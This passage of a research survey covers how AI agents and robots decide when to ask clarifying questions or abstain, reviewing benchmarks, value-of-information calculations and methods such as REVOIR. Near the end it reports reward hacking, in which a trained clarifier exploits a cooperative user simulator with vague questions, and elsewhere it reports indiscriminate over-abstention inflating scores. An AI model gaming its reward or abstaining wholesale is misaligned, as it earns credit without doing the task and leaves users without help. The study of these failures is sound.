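KnowNo did worse on harder instructions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ only in whether one detail is clear. For instance, one version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug, and the other asks for coffee in a mug when there are several. A robot should ask about preferences like this, but it shouldn't need to ask whether to wash vegetables before making a salad.

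One study tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, including GPT-4. In most cases, the robots asked either every time or never. KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous version of an instruction than for the clear version in only 16% of pairs with GPT-4, and in 40% with Llama-3-8B. In most tests, prompting the model to choose an action and label it "certain" or "uncertain" captured the intended action more often than the conformal methods did.

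Ivanova and colleagues also reran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original tasks and got results similar to those of Ren and colleagues. Those tasks were mostly single steps with three or four objects in view, and their simplicity probably contributed to the early success. The GPT models also tended to give almost all the probability to their first choice, which gives a conformal method little information about the alternatives. All four models are now old, and newer ones may spread their probabilities differently.

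Other researchers have changed how conformal methods score options. LAP, one of the two other methods in the *AmbiK* tests, multiplies each option's probability by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. The other, LofreeCP, needs no access to the model's probabilities and relies partly on how often each answer appears in repeated runs. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the planner to work well with conformal prediction. The retrained planner left fewer options in the set and asked for help less often than the methods it was compared with.

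### Knowing when not to answer

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) introduces AbstainEQA, a test of embodied question answering. In this task, an agent answers a person's questions about a building, either from a recorded video or by exploring. Abstaining means withholding an answer, which may include asking for clarification.

The researchers first had 50 people write 500 questions about videos of indoor scenes. When annotators tried to answer them, they found that 32.4% lacked something the agent would need. For the benchmark, annotators wrote 1,636 questions that an agent should not answer, and the researchers paired them with 1,636 answerable ones. The table shows how often two models and a group of people abstained when they should have.

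| Why the agent should abstain | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several? | 4.4% | 3.7% | 88.6% |
| The answer depends on taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 13.4% | 75.2% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of, when there is none? | 39.7% | 13.2% | 94.2% |
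| The agent would have to touch something | What is inside the box? | 60.9% | 25.1% | 98.7% |
| The evidence is missing | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 51.9% | 99.1% |
| All questions | | 42.8% | 22.2% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result of the six models. Both models in the table did much better when evidence was missing from the scene than when the person's meaning was unclear. They did worst when there were several matching objects, as with the two towers.

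However, the scoring was strict and counted any concrete answer as a failure to abstain, even if the model hedged or gave several possibilities. A model that described the contents of each white cabinet would have failed, although the person might have been happy with that answer. The low figures therefore show that models seldom abstained, but not that they always overlooked the problem.

Telling a model that it might need to abstain made it abstain more often, but did not make it better at judging when to abstain. With a short prompt of this kind, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. With a detailed prompt, one exploring agent abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but only half of its abstentions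 were justified. Half of the questions were answerable, so abstaining on every question would have worked as well. Having models reason step by step did not help much either, and it made several of them abstain less.

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at deciding when to abstain from 59.6% to 86.5%, but a version trained on the questions alone, without images, also reached 86.5%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85.9%. The models had learned that certain words, such as "who", tend to appear in unanswerable questions. When the researchers asked "What shape is the mirror?" in a room with one mirror and in a room with several, the trained model gave the same response both times. A trained classifier's good score is therefore weak evidence that it has compared the instruction with the scene, unless it scores worse without the scene.

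Failing to recognise an unclear question also led to wasted searching. When questions were unclear, one exploring agent reached its target in 61.4% of runs, down from 77.2% with clear questions, and processed 43% more images. Questions about missing evidence, or about things the agent would have had to touch, accounted for 45% of the routes that became longer but only 13% of those that became shorter. On such questions the agent tended to keep looking for something that no viewpoint could show.

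### When two objects fit

Models show a similar pattern with instructions to robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given because they were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false belief. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, held back on only 16.5%, but better prompting raised this to 93.6%. A robot that refused every instruction would score 100% on this measure, so the improvement may partly reflect the same indiscriminate caution that Wu and colleagues found.

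Models are better at noticing gaps in an instruction's wording than at noticing that a clearly worded instruction fits several objects. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) paired 480 Japanese instructions with pictures from a robot's point of view. Some instructions had an unclear pronoun, and others left out the object entirely, as Japanese speakers often do. In the rest of the ambiguous cases, the wording was explicit but more than one object fitted. Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, recognised 96.7% of the unclear pronouns and all of the omissions. It recognised only 32.8% of the cases with several objects of the same kind, such as "pass me the mug" when there was more than one mug. It also judged 94.4% of the clear instructions correctly, so it wasn't simply calling everything ambiguous, as two of the other four models almost did. All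 five models were small, and larger ones may do better.

Ding and colleagues' Ambi3D dataset tests whether models can tell ambiguous instructions from clear ones. Without special training, ten existing models judged between 48% and 64% of the instructions correctly. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 52.5%. Many of the models leaned heavily toward one answer. One accepted 94% of the clear instructions but caught only 7% of those that fitted several objects of the same kind.

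Ding and colleagues' own system, AmbiVer, gathers evidence before judging an instruction. It searches a video of the room for objects that match the instruction and identifies which sightings show the same object. It then gives a vision-language model one picture of each candidate and an overhead map of the room. On the whole dataset, AmbiVer judged 66.2% of the instructions correctly, only two percentage points more than the best of the ten models. Ding and colleagues then trained the other models on most of the dataset and tested them against AmbiVer on the remaining 2,131 instructions, where AmbiVer scored 84.8% and the best trained model scored 82.8%. Of the steps that prepare the pictures, matching the sightings mattered most. Without it, AmbiVer's accuracy on the whole dataset fell from 66.2% to 58.6%, because it counted one object seen from two sides as two objects and so judged clear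 instructions to be ambiguous.

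## Weighing a question against acting now

A builder that has noticed two towers still has to decide whether to ask about them. KnowNo applies one cut-off to every decision in a task, so it asks as readily about a harmless choice as about a dangerous one. Decision theory accounts for the stakes by comparing what an agent can expect to achieve with and without an answer.

### The two towers in numbers

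The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by hearing an answer first than by acting now. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

Suppose the builder believes that the architect means the yellow tower with probability 0.7 and the blue one with probability 0.3. It scores 1 for choosing the right tower and 0 for the wrong one. If it acts now, it chooses the yellow tower and has an expected score of 0.7. If it asks and the architect answers correctly, it will score 1. A correct answer therefore raises its expected score by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the builder should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.3.

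Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule in a general form. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) the reward for action *a* if they do. The best action available now is worth:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

Each possible answer *y* to a question would give the agent new probabilities, *b_y*, and perhaps a different best action. The value of the question is the average over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is, minus the value of acting now:

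value of information = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*)

The agent calculates this for each question it is considering and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero.

The answer is worth less if the architect sometimes mixes up the colours. If the architect answers correctly 90% of the time, the builder will choose the right tower 90% of the time, and the answer is worth 0.2. If the architect is right 70% of the time or less, the answer is worth nothing, because the builder would have no reason to switch from the yellow tower even after hearing "blue".

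If a mistake carries a penalty of 5, acting now has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. A correct answer leads to a reward of 1, so it adds 1.8, and almost any question is worth asking. If the builder can also leave the block alone for a reward of 0, it would do that instead of guessing, so the answer adds only 1.

Mistakes may also be easy to fix. Suppose the architect can correct the builder at a cost of *k*, after which the builder moves the block. Acting first then yields:

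0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − *k*) = 1 − 0.3*k*

Asking first yields 1 minus the effort of the question, so the builder should ask only if that effort is less than 0.3*k*. "The blue one or the yellow one?" and its answer take eight words in total, so asking would be worthwhile only if a correction took at least as much effort as about 27 words. This assumes that the builder understands the correction, which the IGLU builders often did not.

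Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't lower the reward an agent should expect, because the agent can ignore it. But the answer is no use if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that offer help, adds that an answer can be useful because it gives the agent permission. So asking "Shall I pay the higher price?" may be worthwhile even if the agent already knows what the user wants to buy.

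### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a rule for choosing among all three options in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He used it in LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

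Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. The values below are only an illustration:

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is *p*, the expected value is *p* for creating one, 0.8 for asking and 1 − *p* for doing nothing. LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and create the appointment when it is above 0.8.

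The thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a question is worth less than 0.5, LookOut should never ask. Users could change the values or set the two thresholds directly.

If a message didn't mention a clear date, LookOut opened the calendar at the most relevant week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz recommended this kind of smaller but correct step when a system is unsure of the details, because it saves the user from undoing a bad guess.

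Horvitz's rule needs a fixed value for asking, which the designer or user has to supply. Howard's method instead calculates that value from what the agent would do after each answer. *Proactive Service Agents* treats Horvitz's rule as one case of a broader scheme with any number of actions, in which asking doesn't have to fall between doing nothing and acting.

### A shared goal that only the user knows

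The assistance game, which Murphy also describes, provides a wider framework for these decisions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game played by a human and a robot. The game begins with a random scene and a random goal. Both players know how likely each goal is, but only the human knows the actual goal. At each step, both players observe the scene, choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on the goal.

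Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to ask useful questions even if the designers add no bonus for them.

From the robot's side, the game is a partially observable decision process, in which an agent has to act on probabilities because it can't see part of the situation, in this case the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can play optimally using only the current scene and the robot's probabilities for each goal, without the full history. A question is then an action like any other, except that it changes the robot's probabilities instead of the scene.

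The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But if the robot assumes that people simply make what they like best, and that all preferences were equally likely beforehand, it will then overestimate the human's liking for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

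The robot therefore learns different things from an action depending on how it thinks people choose their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Suppose the builder assumes that architects name a colour whenever they notice a second tower. If the architect just says "the tower", that would suggest to the builder that the architect has noticed only one, perhaps the one nearest to them.

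*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to building houses in a Minecraft-like world. The assistant works alongside a person without seeing the plan, and more than 10^400 houses are possible. The assistant and the person both earn 1 point for each correct block placed or removed and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search ahead for a good action. Paired with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158. The pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone. In a study with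 real people, participants also took fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant could not ask questions. It learned from watching and from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A correction that takes a single action has a very low *k*, so a question would be worth asking only if it took almost no time or effort.

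### When less uncertainty doesn't help

Many methods choose the question that is likely to reduce uncertainty the most. Expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's current beliefs minus the average entropy after the answer:

expected information gain = *H*(*b*) − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(*b_y*)

A perfect answer about which of the two towers the architect means removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the builder also doesn't know whether the architect is making a castle or a lighthouse, and considers them equally likely whichever tower the architect means. Asking "Is it a castle or a lighthouse?" gains 1 bit, so a builder that maximises information gain would ask that first. But the answer wouldn't affect where the red block goes, so its value for this instruction is 0, compared with 0.3 for the answer about the tower.

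Information gain also ignores the stakes. Asking about the towers gains 0.88 bits whether a mistake costs nothing or 5.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced REVOIR in September 2026. It uses a language model to estimate the numbers that the calculation needs, without any extra training. In the version for answering questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

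1. The model writes five possible meanings of the user's request and rates how well each fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. REVOIR converts the ratings into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would suit each meaning. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, minus the cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it predicts how a user with each meaning in mind would reply. It then updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that.
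4. REVOIR compares the best question with acting now and chooses the option with the higher value.

The value of asking is the expected value of acting after the reply, minus a penalty for having to read the question and write the reply. If REVOIR asks, it adds the real reply to the conversation and starts again.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of acting now. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning. For the two towers, that chance would be 0.3.

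Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. One language model played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The researchers compared REVOIR with a version in which they replaced the task reward with the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the user's true meaning, which turns the value of information into information gain.

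With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and a generous limit on message length, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions and scored 0.553. The information gain version asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that paraphrased the correct answer it was given scored 0.619. REVOIR's main advantage over the information gain version was therefore that it asked fewer questions.

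REVOIR also took corrections into account. With a moderate limit on message length, it asked 3.95 questions per conversation when its first answer was final, but only 1.73 when the user could correct it. Questions and corrections together came to 3.07, so the user did less overall. With the tightest limit, however, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. An agent that kept asking until its entropy was low enough went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, even though it could also have relied on corrections.

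This planning takes a lot of computation. REVOIR processed about four to eight times as much text per conversation as ReAct, depending on the length limit. ReAct is a common method in which a model writes out a thought before each action.

### Making breakfast in ADAPT

For the second test, *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of eight breakfast tasks in a simulated home described in text. A task such as "prepare an omelet for breakfast" doesn't specify how the user likes it. The 16 simulated users have an average of 14.25 preferences each, of which about 5.5 apply to any one task. One user might want non-dairy milk, and another might want drinks before food.

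A program checks whether the agent satisfied or violated each preference that applied. The score is the share of those preferences that the agent satisfied. If the agent never makes the tea, it violates every preference about tea.

All the agents below used Llama-3.1-70B. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned the Reflection-DPO policy to ask about preferences. "Familiar users" are those whose tasks were used for that training or, for the version of REVOIR with examples, those whose preferences were listed in its prompt.

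| Agent | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
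| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for Reflection-DPO, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% better indicates how it would do with a new user, because the prompt already contained the familiar users' preferences. An agent that knew every preference reached only 65.5%, because it sometimes skipped a step, such as buttering the toast.

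Patel and colleagues found that the agent that asked before every action got sidetracked by questions it could have answered itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. They also note that Reflection-DPO's training did not penalise questions. REVOIR was penalised only 0.0005 per question on a task where the maximum reward was 1. It still stopped after about two questions because it predicted that another would hardly help.

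Much of REVOIR's advantage on ADAPT may come from how it represents preferences, not from its rule for asking. One version considered six complete profiles of what the user might like. Without examples, it satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. The version in the table gave a separate probability to each of 16 possible preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil". Both versions used the same rule and asked roughly two questions, but treating preferences separately probably led to better questions and more useful guesses for the planner. The ADAPT results don't include a version that chose questions by information gain, so they don't show how much the value of information contributed.

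### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model judge when to ask. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini on the factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to work on their answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

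This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning made several models less likely to abstain from unanswerable questions. But Madge and colleagues had the impression that models that reasoned asked more questions about building instructions. The effect may depend on the task and the model.

Asking less can work on factual questions, because one answer can cover several meanings. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa without asking anything, it named actors from five productions. With some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of any agent that could ask questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise long answers. A builder rarely has this option, since putting a red block on each tower would leave one for the architect to remove.

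### When the estimates are wrong

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, rewards and penalties that go into it. Dong and colleagues used a similar method in a guessing game. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases from a patient's messages for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped, as it should when more is at stake.

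The value-of-information agent did worse than simpler alternatives when the penalty for asking questions was high. The researchers tuned the simpler rules separately for each penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 5.01 and the best simpler rule scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.10, the agent scored 1.38 and the best simpler rule scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

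The agent asks only when it expects a net gain, so if its estimates had been accurate, it should have done at least as well on average as one that never asked. It probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The researchers did find that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

The penalty for asking a question is also hard to set. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a fifth interruption may annoy a user more than the first. They consider measuring that burden an open problem.

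### Looking only one question ahead

REVOIR assumes that the agent will act right after the next answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the red block could go on either side of either tower, and all four places are equally likely. The right place scores 1, a wrong one scores −5 and doing nothing scores 0. Knowing the tower would still leave two places, and guessing between them would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 on average. The builder would do nothing, so asking about the tower seems worthless, as does asking only about the side. But the two answers together are worth 1, because they identify the right place. An agent that looked two questions ahead would ask both, and one that considered combined questions might ask for the tower and side at once.

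On ADAPT, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before acting. This made the calculation manageable, but the agent starts with only a list of rooms and furniture, and each scene randomly leaves out some food and utensils. If the agent opens the fridge and finds no oat milk, it can no longer ask what the user would like instead. The other agents in the table could ask at any point, which should have given them an advantage.

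All of REVOIR's users were simulated. On ADAPT, the same language model played the user, predicted the user's replies and planned the breakfast, so its predictions may have been more accurate than they would be for a real person. On the factual questions, the simulated user and REVOIR's predictions came from different models. The researchers also tried an inattentive user who answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR's predictions did not account for such replies, but in these tests with two Llama models it still had the best score or came within 0.004 of it.

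## Choosing the question and acting on the answer

An agent that has decided to ask usually has several questions to choose from. Like REVOIR, it can list some candidates and predict how the person would answer each one under every remaining reading of the instruction. When all mistakes are equally bad, a good choice is the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should do the most to narrow down those readings.

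### Four cups

Suppose a person tells a robot to bring "the cup", and the robot sees a white cup, a green cup, and two red cups side by side. Each of the four is equally likely to be the one the person means, and the robot may ask only yes-or-no questions.

If it starts with "Is it red?", either answer leaves two cups, and one more question settles the matter. The robot always needs two questions. If it starts with "Is it white?", it finishes after one question a quarter of the time. Otherwise it asks "Is it green?", and if the answer is no again, it needs a third question to tell the red cups apart. The average is:

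¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.25

The table adds two first questions that allow more than a yes or no.

| First question | Information gain | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it white?" | 0.81 bits | 2.25 |
| "Is it red?" | 1 bit | 2 |
| "What colour is it?" | 1.5 bits | 1.5 |
| "The white one, the green one, the left red one or the right red one?" | 2 bits | 1 |

The order of questions matters more when there are more objects. With 16 equally likely cups, an agent needs four turns to identify the right one if each question halves the group, but 8.4 on average if it asks about one cup at a time.

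The best order of questions also depends on the probabilities. If the person usually drinks from the white cup, so its probability is 0.7 and each of the others has 0.1, starting with "Is it white?" takes 1.5 questions on average. Starting with "Is it red?" still takes two.

### Questions that are easy to answer

These calculations assume that the person can answer every question equally well, but someone who remembers a book's title may not remember its size. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a question-selection method for robots that takes this into account. A vision-language model lists the colour, size, shape, material, text and illustrations of each candidate object. The robot then asks about the attribute with the highest information gain. If several attributes are tied, it picks the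 one people find easiest to recall.

To find out what people recall, the researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books and drinks, and colour ranked first for cups. Size ranked last for every kind of object.

The researchers then compared three ways of writing a single question about a scene. With their method, the robot identified the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the same model wrote questions freely and 73.7% when the model chose one attribute itself. People also ranked the method's questions easiest to answer. For a shelf of books, the robot using this method asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" When the model wrote freely, the robot mentioned seeing several books, named one and asked which to bring.

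The test used only scenes where one well-chosen attribute was enough. It also did not include a version that used information gain without the recall ranking, so it doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions

A yes-or-no question is easy to answer but can provide at most one bit of information. A choice between *n* options can provide up to log₂ *n* bits, but the person has to read the whole list. An open question has no such limit, but the agent has to interpret the answer.

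Two yes-or-no questions about the four cups take eight to ten words, including the answers, and interrupt the person twice. Listing all four cups interrupts only once but takes at least 16 words. "Which cup?" and an answer such as "the left red one" take six words. But this question works only if the person knows which cups are there. Someone in another room might say "the red one", which still leaves two possible cups.

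*GuessingGame* (2025), which tests a language model on identifying a hidden object, reports that open questions brought more information on average than yes-or-no questions. "What material is the object made of?" gets a useful answer for any object, whereas "Is it metal?" may reveal little if the answer is no. Even so, only 5.9% of the model's questions were open.

Lists and yes-or-no questions can also mislead when the right option is missing. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a robot arm with a camera on its hand. In one scene, the person wanted a box of digestive tablets that was outside the camera's view. One version kept its camera still and offered two other objects. The person chose one, so the robot selected the wrong box. Another version listed the boxes it could see and said the digestive tablets were not among them. When the person repeated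 the name, it kept searching and found the box.

Looking around can also improve the wording of a question. From its starting position, the robot could describe medicine boxes only by features such as "a colorful pattern", but after moving closer it could read their names. The person could then reply with what they needed, which was something to treat stomach problems. The researchers counted this as a sufficient answer, although it arguably fitted both the digestive tablets and a box of probiotics.

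But moving to get another view takes time. In five scenes where another view would reveal the missing detail, the moving robot needed no questions but took between one and 16 extra views. The versions with a fixed camera solved each of these scenes with one question. A person standing nearby might prefer answering a question to waiting for 16 views.

Agents also tend to ask several things at once. In *LHAW*, a language model judge found problems with question quality in 45% to 97% of the runs in which an agent asked a question, depending on the agent. The most common problem was packing several questions into one, which is harder to answer fully. Combining questions can still help if it saves an interruption, as when a builder needs to know both which tower and which side.

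A relevant question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to consider both how much the missing information matters and whether the user is likely to have it. On software engineering tasks, CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

### Needs the person never mentioned

People may not know that a task requires certain information. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8. The customer gives their name and ZIP code but doesn't have the order number and no longer remembers their email address. One agent asks for these details sixteen times and never changes the boots. A better agent finds the account by name and ZIP code, uses it to find the order, and then finds size 8 boots in the same material.

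The researchers distinguish two ways of pursuing unstated needs. Horizontal proactivity means looking for something the agent can already tell it needs, such as the account. Vertical proactivity means following up on a need that only becomes clear from what the agent has found, such as the order listed in the account.

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do both. Its "questions" were searches of a collection of texts, not questions to a person. During training, they paused a run, sampled eight alternative questions and continued the run from each. The model learned to prefer questions that led to more of the required evidence. On MuSiQue, a set of problems that require several lookups in sequence, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the untrained model after the same number of searches.

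The researchers then used the model, without further training, in a simulated customer-service agent. Success on shop tasks rose from 13% to 34% with one version of the prompt and from 12% to 32% with the other, and the agent asked slightly fewer questions. The test had only 25 shop tasks and no real customers.

The model was less good at judging when to stop. On MuSiQue development tasks, it stopped at only 43% of the points where it already had everything it needed. On another set of questions, it often stopped before finding the evidence the answer depended on. It found more evidence in the main tests, but its answers did not measurably improve in any of them.

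Some unstated needs are preferences that aren't recorded anywhere. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, found that agents often produced a plausible result but didn't resolve such preferences until the user stated them.

### Training a model to ask informative questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used information gain as a reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They added a small language model, the clarifier, to agents that handle customer requests for a simulated shop and airline. After each action an agent takes, the clarifier reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

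The reward measures how much the exchange helps the clarifier predict the customer's true goal, which the researchers know. If the text of the goal has *L* tokens, or word pieces, the reward is:

reward = [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)] / *L*

Not asking earns 0. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay any difference with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange reveals nothing new and earns −0.05. Asking how they want to pay reveals the gift card number and earns 0.65, which means each token of the goal becomes about 1.9 times as likely on average.

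Training the clarifier cut its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The agent's average success rate was 17.8% with the trained clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 15.4% with none. With the trained clarifier, the agent solved about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks than it did with none. There was little room for improvement, because the agent solved only 18% of tasks even when the customer explained everything at the start. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one.

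Rewarding questions that another language model considered good was less successful. This version asked 2.9 questions per task and reduced success to 13.2%.

The information-gain reward also had a loophole. In early experiments, the clarifier learned to ask whether the customer would like to provide any additional information. The cooperative user simulator then revealed the next part of the goal, so the clarifier earned a high reward without working out what was missing. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulator that answered vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

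### How an answer changes what the agent does

The simplest way to use an answer is to add it to the text the agent reads. Most agents based on language models do this, so the instruction, the question and the answer all become input for choosing the next action.

An agent that keeps a probability for each object can update those probabilities after an answer instead of removing objects. Suppose the robot asks whether the cup is red, and the person says yes but answers such questions correctly only 90% of the time. The two red cups now have a probability of 0.45 each, and the white and green cups have 0.05 each. If the person then rejects both red cups, the robot can return to the other two. Terashima and colleagues' system, which removes every cup that doesn't match an answer, would have none left.

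A robot also has to turn the answer into movement, and many early tests with dialogue simplified this step. *TEACh* (2021) contains more than 3,000 sessions in which a Commander, who knows a household task, guides a Follower, who carries it out in a simulated home. In two of its three tests, the agent reads recorded dialogue and never has to ask a question itself. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022) gives an example in which the Follower asks "How many do I need?" and the Commander answers "One". In the third test, programs play both roles, and rule-based agents succeeded about 24% of the time, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). DialFRED let household agents ask questions as they worked, while HandMeThat had them interpret vague requests by watching what the person had been doing. Researchers still use TEACh, for example in *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026), but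 in newer tests such as Ramrakhya and colleagues' cup task, the agent asks its own questions and a simulator answers them. As Lin and colleagues point out, TEACh, DialFRED and the cup task's robot all rely on ready-made actions such as "move right".

### Ask-to-Clarify: from an answer to a movement

Lin and colleagues' system, Ask-to-Clarify, controls a real robot arm directly. Its planner, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, handles the dialogue with the person. A second network, the motor executor, is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of movements.

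Once the person has said which fruit to put on the plate, the planner writes the complete instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate". An adapter between the two networks adjusts the numbers that represent this instruction to fit what the cameras show, and the executor uses the result to move the arm.

The researchers first train the planner on artificial dialogues with one to three rounds of questions and answers. They then freeze the planner and train only the adapter and the executor, using 410 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm by remote control.

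The frozen planner and the adapter were both essential. When the researchers let even part of the planner change during the second stage, it could no longer resolve unclear instructions, and the robot failed every trial of the fruit task. When they replaced the adapter with a simple average, the numbers for "apple", "orange" and "peach" instructions became almost identical, so the executor could not distinguish which fruit to pick up, even though the planner could interpret the answer. With the adapter and a frozen planner, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials.

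The researchers tested each of the 11 tasks 20 times.

| System | Instruction it received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| π₀, a robot control model that can't ask questions | Complete | 79.1% |
| 72-billion-parameter planner with π₀ | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| 72-billion-parameter planner with ready-made actions | Ambiguous | 8.6% |

Ask-to-Clarify did about as well when it had to ask questions as when it received the complete instruction from the start, so very little went wrong in the dialogue. The small differences between the top three systems could be due to chance. The system with ready-made actions failed mainly because it misjudged where objects were and couldn't correct its movements, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it asked questions. Ask-to-Clarify succeeded in only half of the trials that required dropping a cube through a narrow slot.

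Every test task had two or three possible meanings, all of which appeared in the training demonstrations, so the results don't show whether the arm could act on an answer that named an unfamiliar object.

### Answers that get ignored, arrive too late or fade

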